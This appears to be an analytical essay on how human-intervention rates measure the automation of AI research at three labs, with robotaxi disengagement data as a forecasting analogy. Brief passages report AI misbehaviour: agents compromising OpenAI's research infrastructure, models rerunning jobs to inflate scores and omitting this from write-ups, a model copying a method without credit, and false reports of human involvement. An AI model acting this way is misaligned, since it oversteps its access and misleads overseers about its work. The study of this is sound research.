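Excluding uncertain outcomes makes the success rates more trustworthy but the remaining tasks less typical. A bug fix usually passes or fails its tests, but it may take months to find out whether an agent proposed a good research direction. The excluded tasks are therefore probably more open-ended, and people probably steer agents more closely on them. Requiring at least 50 sessions removes the largest fluctuations, but a share of 50% measured on 50 independent sessions still has a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

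OpenAI defines a researcher as anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Their use of agents is uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while someone at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. If heavy users also ran more sessions, the averages may mostly reflect how those heavy users work.

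OpenAI's statement that over half of these tasks involved an intervention implies a minimum hourly rate. With a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance that a task of length $T$ has at least one intervention is $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. Taking six hours as the typical length,

$$1 - e^{-6\lambda} > 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda > \frac{\ln 2}{6} \approx 0.12$$

interventions per human-equivalent hour, or about one every 8.7 hours. The minimum would be 0.17 if every task took four hours and 0.09 if every task took eight.

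The true rate could be much higher, since "over half" could mean 51% or 90%. At 90%, the rate would be 0.38 per hour. "At least one" also covers both a single reply and a dozen corrections. If 55% of six-hour tasks have an intervention, the constant-rate model gives 0.13 per hour, but if each of those tasks had five interventions, the true rate would be 0.46 per hour.

Labelling errors could instead make the share too high. OpenAI doesn't say how often its classifier is wrong, or whether it also used AI to detect interventions. If it did, and the AI reported human involvement that hadn't happened, as Claude sometimes does, the effect could be large. Mislabelling a fifth of the tasks that had no intervention would raise a true share of 40% to a measured share of 52%.

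The restriction to successful tasks matters even more, because including failures could raise or lower the rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 six-hour tasks and succeed at 60, and people intervene in 33 of those 60, or 55%. If people also tried hard to rescue the failing tasks and intervened in 36 of the other 40, then 69% of all tasks had an intervention, and the implied rate is 0.20 per hour. If instead many tasks failed because nobody was watching, and people intervened in only 8 of the 40, the share is 41% and the implied rate is 0.09 per hour, which is below the minimum calculated from successes alone.

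Counting only successes can also make improving agents look worse. Suppose that in January agents finish 30 of 100 tasks alone and 20 with help, and fail at the other 50. In July they finish 40 alone and 40 with help, and fail at 20. The agents have improved, but the share of successes that involved help has risen from 40% to 50%.

What a forecaster would most like to know is how many of the attempted tasks agents completed without help. That share is

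$$s \times (1 - p),$$

where $s$ is the success rate and $p$ is the share of successes with an intervention. It is 27% in the example of 60 successes. If OpenAI's labels are right, its agents completed fewer than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, because $p$ is above 0.5 and $s$ can't be more than 1. This conclusion doesn't depend on the constant-rate model or on what happened in the failed tasks, though it covers only tasks with a known outcome.

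Figures for the last part of July may not be comparable with those for earlier months. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that hosted its training environments and later restored it with many more restrictions. Researchers may have given agents different tasks after that, or had to approve more of their actions.

OpenAI also has evidence that its staff are asking each other for less help. An intervention count would miss this because it only counts human help given to agents. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. The decline suggests that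 agents now solve problems that used to require a specialist.

The time agents spend working is less informative. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. Running more agents in parallel raises this figure even if they need constant correction.

### Google DeepMind's autonomous pull requests

Google DeepMind published its figure in October 2026 as part of a safety assessment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI R&D while humans remain involved. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the company's data, 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous as of September, up from 7.5% in April.

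As Huxiu explains it, "fully autonomous" means that a pull request took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. An engineer could therefore correct the agent once, or twice if the opening request doesn't count as a round, and the pull request would still qualify. A round might be anything from a single word to a page of detailed criticism.

DeepMind was arguing that humans remain involved, but its generous definition of autonomy worked slightly against that conclusion, because a stricter one would have produced a smaller share and made human involvement look greater. This makes it harder to dismiss the low figure as a way of looking cautious. DeepMind also had a safety threshold to consider. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists both of DeepMind's critical capability levels for machine-learning R&D as not reached.

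AI wrote most of the code in 91.3% of code changes but worked autonomously in only 11.9% of pull requests, so writing code is clearly very different from working autonomously. Huxiu describes the other 88.1% of pull requests as work in which people had to set the direction, correct the agent repeatedly or rewrite core parts, though people presumably wrote some of those pull requests themselves. If the 91.3% and 11.9% figures cover the same changes, and AI wrote all the autonomous ones, about 79% of changes were mostly AI-written but not autonomous, and about 9% were mostly human-written.

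The rise from 7.5% to 11.9% is probably too large to be due to chance. It would be outside the margin of error with about 350 independent pull requests in each month, and a company the size of Google DeepMind surely has many more.

A change in the kind of work is a bigger concern. Suppose 75 of 1,000 pull requests are autonomous in April. By September, the only change is that staff have started using agents for 50 additional typo fixes, each of which needs one instruction. Those fixes alone would raise the autonomous share to 125 of 1,050, or 11.9%, which is enough to reproduce the entire increase.

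Even if the mix stayed the same, a share below a cutoff can rise much faster than the average amount of help falls. Suppose instructions arrive at a constant rate and all pull requests are of similar size, with an average of $m$ rounds after the opening request. The chance of fewer than three is

$$e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right).$$

This equals 7.5% when $m$ is about 5.7 and 11.9% when $m$ is about 5.1. The autonomous share rises by 59%, but the average number of rounds falls by only 12%, or 14% if the opening request counts as a round. Real pull requests vary a lot in size, so these averages are only illustrative, but they show why the 59% rise shouldn't be read as a measure of how much less help the agents needed.

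DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people could still be steering most of the work.

### Whether any two figures can be compared

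| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Average interventions per session | Share of successful tasks with at least one intervention | Share of pull requests with fewer than three rounds of instruction |
| Definition of an intervention | None in the post | None in the post | Closest equivalent is a round of instruction |
| Work covered | Staff's Claude Code sessions | Research staff's four-to-eight-hour tasks with a known outcome | Pull requests inside the company |
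| Period | August to December 2025 | About six months of 2026 | April to September 2026 |
| Method | Claude judged complexity and success | An AI classifier judged success | Count of instruction rounds |
| Result | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 | Over half | Rose from 7.5% to 11.9% |
| Most useful missing detail | Length of sessions | Interventions in failed tasks | Size and type of changes |

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's figures look the easiest to compare, because one can convert an average into a share below a cutoff. If each Anthropic session produced one pull request and interventions arrived at a constant rate, an average of 3.3 interventions per session would mean that 36% of pull requests had fewer than three. Anthropic's agents would then seem three times as likely as Google DeepMind's to work autonomously.

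But a pull request may take several sessions. If each took two, the average would be 6.6 interventions and the share would be 4%, about a third of Google DeepMind's figure. The ranking therefore depends on the number of sessions per pull request, which Anthropic's post doesn't give. Even with that number, a reader comparing the two companies would have to assume that an intervention at Anthropic means the same as a round of instruction at Google DeepMind.

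Comparing Anthropic's figure with OpenAI's requires knowing how many hours a session's work would take a human. At OpenAI's minimum of 0.12 interventions per hour, a session with 3.3 interventions would contain about 28 hours of human work. At 0.38 per hour, it would still contain nearly nine. Both seem long for an average session in late 2025, when the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic probably counted smaller acts as interventions, or its agents needed more help in 2025 than OpenAI's did in 2026. The published figures aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

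Using Claude Code's running time doesn't avoid this problem. Anthropic warned against a similar comparison between its longest turns and METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and Anthropic's is the time Claude ran. A fast agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

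OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the closest in time, but they divide by different things. OpenAI's statistic covers only tasks that an agent attempted and finished successfully. Google DeepMind's covers all pull requests, apparently including those that people wrote. Suppose agents at OpenAI attempted 60% of the tasks in some category, succeeded at 70% of those and needed no help with 45% of the successes. Dividing by all the tasks gives

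$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.45 \approx 19\%.$$

The same agents run without human intervention in 45% of cases by one method and 19% by the other. The two companies also use different cutoffs. OpenAI counts a task with one correction as needing an intervention, but Google DeepMind can count it as autonomous.

So none of the three pairs supports a ranking of the companies. Comparing trends is a little safer, because a company's own definition matters less if it stays the same. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's figures both moved towards less human help, which is weak evidence that this is happening at more than one company. The rates of change are too uncertain to compare. Anthropic's average fell by 39% in four months and Google DeepMind's rounds of instruction fell by perhaps 12% in five, but the second figure depends on assuming that all pull requests are alike.

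Anthropic's average and OpenAI's breakdown by task length also don't separate capabilities research from safety research. Chan and colleagues consider it important to know whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research. A low intervention rate in safety research would have quite different consequences from a low one in training more capable models.

The companies could make much of their data comparable without agreeing on a single headline figure. For each range of task length, each company could publish the share of attempted tasks with no interventions, one, two, and three or more, and split each share into successes and failures. OpenAI already groups tasks by length, and Google DeepMind must already count rounds of instruction to apply its cutoff. Readers could then use these shares to calculate an average like Anthropic's, a share like OpenAI's or a cutoff like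 Google DeepMind's. They would still need each company's definition of an intervention, and ideally a few sample sessions that all three companies had labelled.

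## Forecasting autonomous research from an intervention rate

A forecaster could extrapolate a falling intervention rate to estimate when agents will need no help. We can test this method on California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars, because people could have extrapolated those in the same way and we now know what happened to the cars.

### What disengagement rates predicted

The table lists Waymo's and Cruise's miles per disengagement alongside their main steps towards driverless service. Each rate is rounded and covers the twelve months ending 30 November.

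| Year | Waymo | Cruise | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,300 | Waymo runs some cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat (November) |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 | Waymo opens a paid taxi service in Phoenix, mostly with drivers aboard (December) |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 | Cruise postpones its planned driverless taxi service (July) |
| 2020 | 30,000 | 28,500 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix (October); Cruise tests driverless cars in San Francisco (December) |
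| 2021 | 8,000 | 42,000 | Waymo starts carrying passengers in San Francisco, with drivers aboard (August) |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 96,000 | Cruise starts charging for driverless rides in San Francisco (June) |

A forecaster looking at intervention rates in early 2020 would have seen Waymo and Cruise almost level and Zoox far behind, at about 1,700 miles per intervention. They would naturally have predicted that the two leaders would soon run cars without drivers. Both were doing so within a year, which counts in the measure's favour.

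The date was harder to predict, because Waymo didn't remove its drivers at any particular disengagement rate. It first ran cars with no one in the driver's seat in 2017, when its cars averaged 5,600 miles per disengagement. More than two years later, when its cars drove over twice as far between disengagements, Claims Journal reported that its Phoenix taxis usually still had a driver.

A forecaster could have chosen a threshold for driverless service, such as the human crash rate. Kalra and Paddock's report for RAND put that rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. Waymo's miles per disengagement grew about 1.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2019. At that pace, the figure would have reached 526,000 in 2026, more than five years after Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. The threshold was far too strict because most disengagements don't prevent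 a crash. Someone who extrapolated only the fourfold jump from 2015 to 2016 would have predicted about 350,000 miles per disengagement for 2019, 27 times the actual figure.

By early 2023 the forecaster would have wrongly favored Cruise over Waymo, because Cruise's cars were driving more than five times as far between disengagements. That October, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits the same month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise's rate came from cars with a driver aboard and couldn't have shown how a driverless car would handle such a rare event.

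Small fleets sometimes topped the table. Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo in 2019, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, but its average was based on six disengagements. AutoX, a start-up that never opened a driverless taxi service in California, led in 2021 with a single disengagement in about 50,000 miles. Under the constant-rate model, one disengagement in that distance is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 9,000 to 2 million miles per disengagement.

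Ranking companies by how fast they improved would have worked even worse. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, while driving fewer test miles, but cancelled its car project in 2024. Zoox's rate barely changed in 2019, but the company opened driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas in 2025.

A disengagement rate also stops being useful once a car has no safety driver, although remote staff may still help it. Regulators and researchers now judge driverless services mainly by comparing their crashes per mile with those of people driving on similar roads. AI research would need a similar change, because an agent that nobody watches has an intervention rate of zero whether its research is excellent or worthless. Someone would have to check whether its results are sound.

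Forecasts for AI research also require more assumptions. To predict faster AI progress from a falling intervention rate, a forecaster must assume that the trend will continue, that the remaining interventions resemble those that have already disappeared, that few interventions mean little human contribution, and that autonomy speeds up progress.

### Will the trend continue?

Anthropic averaged 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 and 3.3 in December, which is consistent with very different forecasts. A straight line through the two points reaches zero in June 2026. A curve that falls by the same percentage every four months gives 0.75 interventions in December 2026 and 0.17 in December 2027, and never reaches zero. The data don't determine which curve to use or how few interventions count as autonomy, so the forecaster has to choose both.

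The best argument for extrapolating is that a closely related trend has lasted for years. Kinniment and colleagues report that METR's time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

Even so, it is hard to tell from a few months of data whether a trend has changed. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But METR's margin of error for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was consistent with almost any trend. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to Cotra's original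 prediction. METR had changed its tasks in between, so this result doesn't cleanly confirm the January forecast, but abandoning it in March would have been premature.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on AI R&D and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. He adds that other methods give similar dates, but this agreement supports the forecast only if those methods don't depend on the same recent acceleration.

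Benchmark trends may also be a poor guide to trends in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models inside and outside the companies reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

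Part of the gap may come from tasks nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Staff sometimes give agents a job with a missing file or an unclear goal. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured time horizon will be very short even if it is good at long tasks.

OpenAI's other results fit this explanation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 80% of 52-minute tasks. Twelve minutes is far less, which suggests many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length.

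Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Impossible tasks could explain this too, because they cap the success rate however good the agents are. But an intervention rate comes from the same messy work, and impossible tasks may also keep it from falling to zero, since even a very good agent needs a person to supply a missing file.

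### Are the remaining interventions like the earlier ones?

Companies will probably get rid of the easiest interventions first. Suppose people intervene 100 times a quarter, 80 times to fix errors that a test could catch and 20 times to correct poor judgement. If the error fixes halve every quarter and the judgement corrections stay at 20, the total falls from 100 to 60 and then to 40. Extending that curve for another year gives a forecast of about 6 interventions a quarter, but the actual number would be 21, nearly all of them about judgement.

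This is only an example, but current training methods do favour work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when success is quick and easy to verify. A bug fix is much quicker and easier to verify than a choice of research direction.

METR's November results show a similar difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters more here because designing good tests of AI systems is an everyday part of AI research.

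Models' judgement is weak today but may still be improving. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. If judgement is improving more slowly than coding, the total number of interventions would fall quickly at first and then more slowly, without levelling off. A forecaster would need separate trends for the two kinds of intervention, and would have few events to work with for the rarer kind.

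Equal steps on a chart may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian showed this for task length, and it could also be true of halving an intervention rate. Going from eight interventions a day to four might take a better coding model, while going from one a day to one every two days might take an agent that recognises when a whole line of research has failed.

### Do few interventions mean little human contribution?

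Counting interventions can badly understate what people contribute. *When does autoresearch need a human?*, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, describes an experiment that shows this. The experiment used Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, in which an agent repeatedly changes a training script, runs it and keeps whatever scores best. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to improve a small language model using pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The score was the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model matched the labels. The model scored exactly 0.5 before training.

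The agent worked alone for about eight hours and went through 50 experiments, five of which failed before starting. It adjusted learning rates, added noise and tried several training objectives. One run reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't repeat it. Its final recipe scored 0.492, which by the agent's own measure was slightly worse than the model it started with.

A researcher then opened a conversation with the same Claude model, showed it the results and asked it to assess them and propose something the loop hadn't tried. Within minutes, Claude suggested training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and using only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This recipe scored 0.628. Claude then proposed a variation that scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes guiding Claude.

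Prolific also had 305 people compare answers from the models. They preferred the first guided recipe to the untrained model 66% of the time and the second 60% of the time. They preferred the two recipes Prolific tested from the autonomous run about 52% of the time, which could easily be chance.

Five minutes is about 1% of eight hours, so measured by human time, this project would be 99% autonomous. Counting the initial prompt and the check on the proposed recipes gives two interventions in about 50 experiments. Almost all of the useful improvement came after both interventions.

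The researcher didn't supply the winning idea, though. During its autonomous run, the agent had already noted that added weights might be worth trying, but it spent its remaining experiments on other things. The researcher prompted it to reconsider, which a timer could also have done. If a scheduled message every ten experiments works just as well, Prolific found a simple way to make agents more autonomous rather than a lasting need for people. Prolific has proposed this test but hasn't run it.

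The result also comes from a single run on one small model, as Prolific acknowledges. The agent might have found the better recipe on another attempt, or after 50 more experiments. Many interventions also achieve far less than this one. For example, most approvals of routine jobs could be dropped without affecting the research.

People also contribute before the first intervention. Prolific's staff chose the problem, the dataset and the score. Their choice of score affected the result, because it ranked the untrained model above both autonomous recipes, while people comparing the answers ranked that model last. A researcher may also spend a month finding a question that an agent then works on for a week without help. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

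Prolific ran the autonomous stage first, so it could roughly compare the guided result with what the agent achieved alone. Companies could make the same comparison more often by copying sessions and letting the copies continue without help.

### Does autonomy speed up progress?

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share $s$ of that time goes to steps that stay at human speed. If AI makes everything else $k$ times faster, the project takes $s + (1-s)/k$, so the speed-up is

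$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k} < \frac{1}{s}.$$

With $s = 0.2$, making the rest ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents can't make it more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

An intervention rate is a poor guide to $s$, because $s$ includes the time an agent spends waiting. If an agent asks one question a day and a researcher needs five minutes to answer it, the help takes hardly any labour. But if the question arrives at midnight and the researcher answers at nine in the morning, the project loses nine hours. A company could cut such delays by answering questions around the clock, without reducing the number of interventions.

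In other projects, removing people would save almost no time. Prolific's agent spent most of its eight hours running experiments of about ten minutes each. Without the five minutes of guidance, the project would have been about 1% shorter, while computers twice as fast would have cut hours from it.

The bound of $1/s$ applies only while the project keeps the same steps. Researchers can change those steps by having agents try ten ideas while one waits for review, or by skipping a review that adds little. It is best to measure $s$ again after any such change.

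*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve two to three times faster. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find over time, so Cotra's final guess is that researchers must work about ten times faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of around twelve times from internal models.

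Cotra's estimate is higher than Redwood Research's guess of fivefold and well below the fortyfold that Anthropic's earlier figures implied. The result depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for computing power, which nobody has measured well, so even a forecaster who knew exactly when agents would stop needing help would be unsure how much faster progress would become.

Progress at Anthropic has sped up, although research there is not yet fully autonomous. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that the models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

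The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

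Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, even though AI was doing more of its coding. The News International reports that the share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, and that the autonomous share of pull requests rose too. The company's internal index of capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

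Koray Kavukcuoglu's later statement that self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains seems to conflict with this, but both could be true. The October report used data up to September, and AI may have become more useful since. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and AI could help a company release models faster without making each one a bigger improvement on the last.

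AI can also contribute a lot to progress while the trend stays steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help. To test this, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed with its 2025 tools, and such estimates are very uncertain. Its finding is therefore evidence that more autonomous coding hasn't yet produced a visible acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI contributes nothing.

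OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of research activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### What other indicators add

METR's time horizons measure what agents can do without help on tasks that stay the same from one model to the next. The score doesn't change when people delegate easier work or reviewers get tired, which makes it a useful check on a falling intervention rate. If agents at a company suddenly seem to need half as much help but their model's time horizon has hardly changed, the company should first look for a change in its work or its reviewers.

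Their main weakness is that most of the tasks have clear answers. They also depend on human timings, which are uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the measured horizons by 28% to 47%.

In InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, agents must complete a whole research project. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours on AI chips and had to invent a new way to train a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

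On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Epoch AI put the gain at 15% after adjusting for how much slower Sol's method made training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training jobs until random variation gave them a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

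In these projects, two agents used 6,000 hours of chip time and wrote up their findings without needing human intervention, so an intervention count would have made the projects look ideal. Epoch AI had to check the results to learn that the agents had discovered almost nothing.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the paper's method without saying so. Fable 5 did no better than the paper even when Epoch AI gave it the text. This suggests that agents have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

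The test is demanding in that Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, which most human researchers with the same resources wouldn't have discovered either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting point and computing power. The test also covers only one paper, so the 15% is better evidence that agents can't yet do this reliably than of how far they have left to go. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

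Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, chosen to reveal the effects of automation as well as its extent. Several would help interpret an intervention rate:

- randomised comparisons of people, AI, and people working with AI show whether human help still improves results
- records of researchers' time show whether help has moved somewhere the count misses
- reviews of past oversight show how many errors escaped
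- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions shows whether automation has spread beyond routine work
- researcher headcount, the division of computing power and the share of spending that goes to equipment show whether the company is replacing labour

The last group is hard for individual teams to manipulate because it comes from payrolls and accounts. But it responds slowly and can change for other reasons. A company may stop hiring because it has run out of money, or buy more chips because a competitor did.

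Chan and colleagues also distinguish how much oversight AI R&D needs from how much it gets, and call the difference the oversight gap. A falling intervention rate could mean that agents need less oversight, which would narrow the gap, or that people provide less of it, which would widen the gap.

Even with good access, people can disagree about whether automation has passed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

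### Telling real autonomy from its imitations

Four indicators together would distinguish the most likely reasons for a fall in a company's overall intervention rate, but no single one is enough. The table shows what one would expect if each reason operated alone. Human time here includes time spent writing instructions, supervising, and repairing work later, and is divided by human-equivalent hours.

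| Reason for the fall | Standardised rate | Escaped errors | Human time | Results of whole projects done without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents need less help | Falls | Steady or fall | Falls | Improve |
| Reviewers overlook more | Falls | Rise | Falls | No change |
| Help moves to instructions or later repairs | Falls | Steady | Steady | No change |
| Staff delegate easier work | Steady | Steady or fall | Falls | No change |
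| People make fewer but more valuable interventions | Falls | Steady | Falls | Little change |

The last column matters most for the case in the bottom row, which resembles Prolific's experiment. In that case, the first three indicators would look the same as when agents really improve. Only a project without any human help would show that the results had depended mostly on a few minutes of guidance.

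In practice several of these changes will happen together. Suppose agents improve, reviewers become less careful and staff delegate harder work in the same quarter. The standardised rate would remove the effect of harder work, and the estimate of escaped errors would show roughly how much of the remaining fall came from careless review. The company could then probably tell whether better agents explained most of the change or very little of it, though not the exact share.

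To forecast faster progress, a forecaster also needs to track the capabilities of new models and the computing power used to develop them. If capabilities improve faster while computing power grows at its usual rate and agents need less help, AI's contribution becomes a much more plausible explanation. The forecaster would also have to allow for any heavy hiring or changes in training methods at the company.

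A company can calculate an intervention rate by the next morning, but it may need months to find escaped errors or run a large project without help. The most recent part of any forecast will therefore depend on the intervention rate, which is the easiest of these measures to misread. A cautious forecaster could publish an estimate with a wide range based on the intervention rate, then revise it when the slower results come in.
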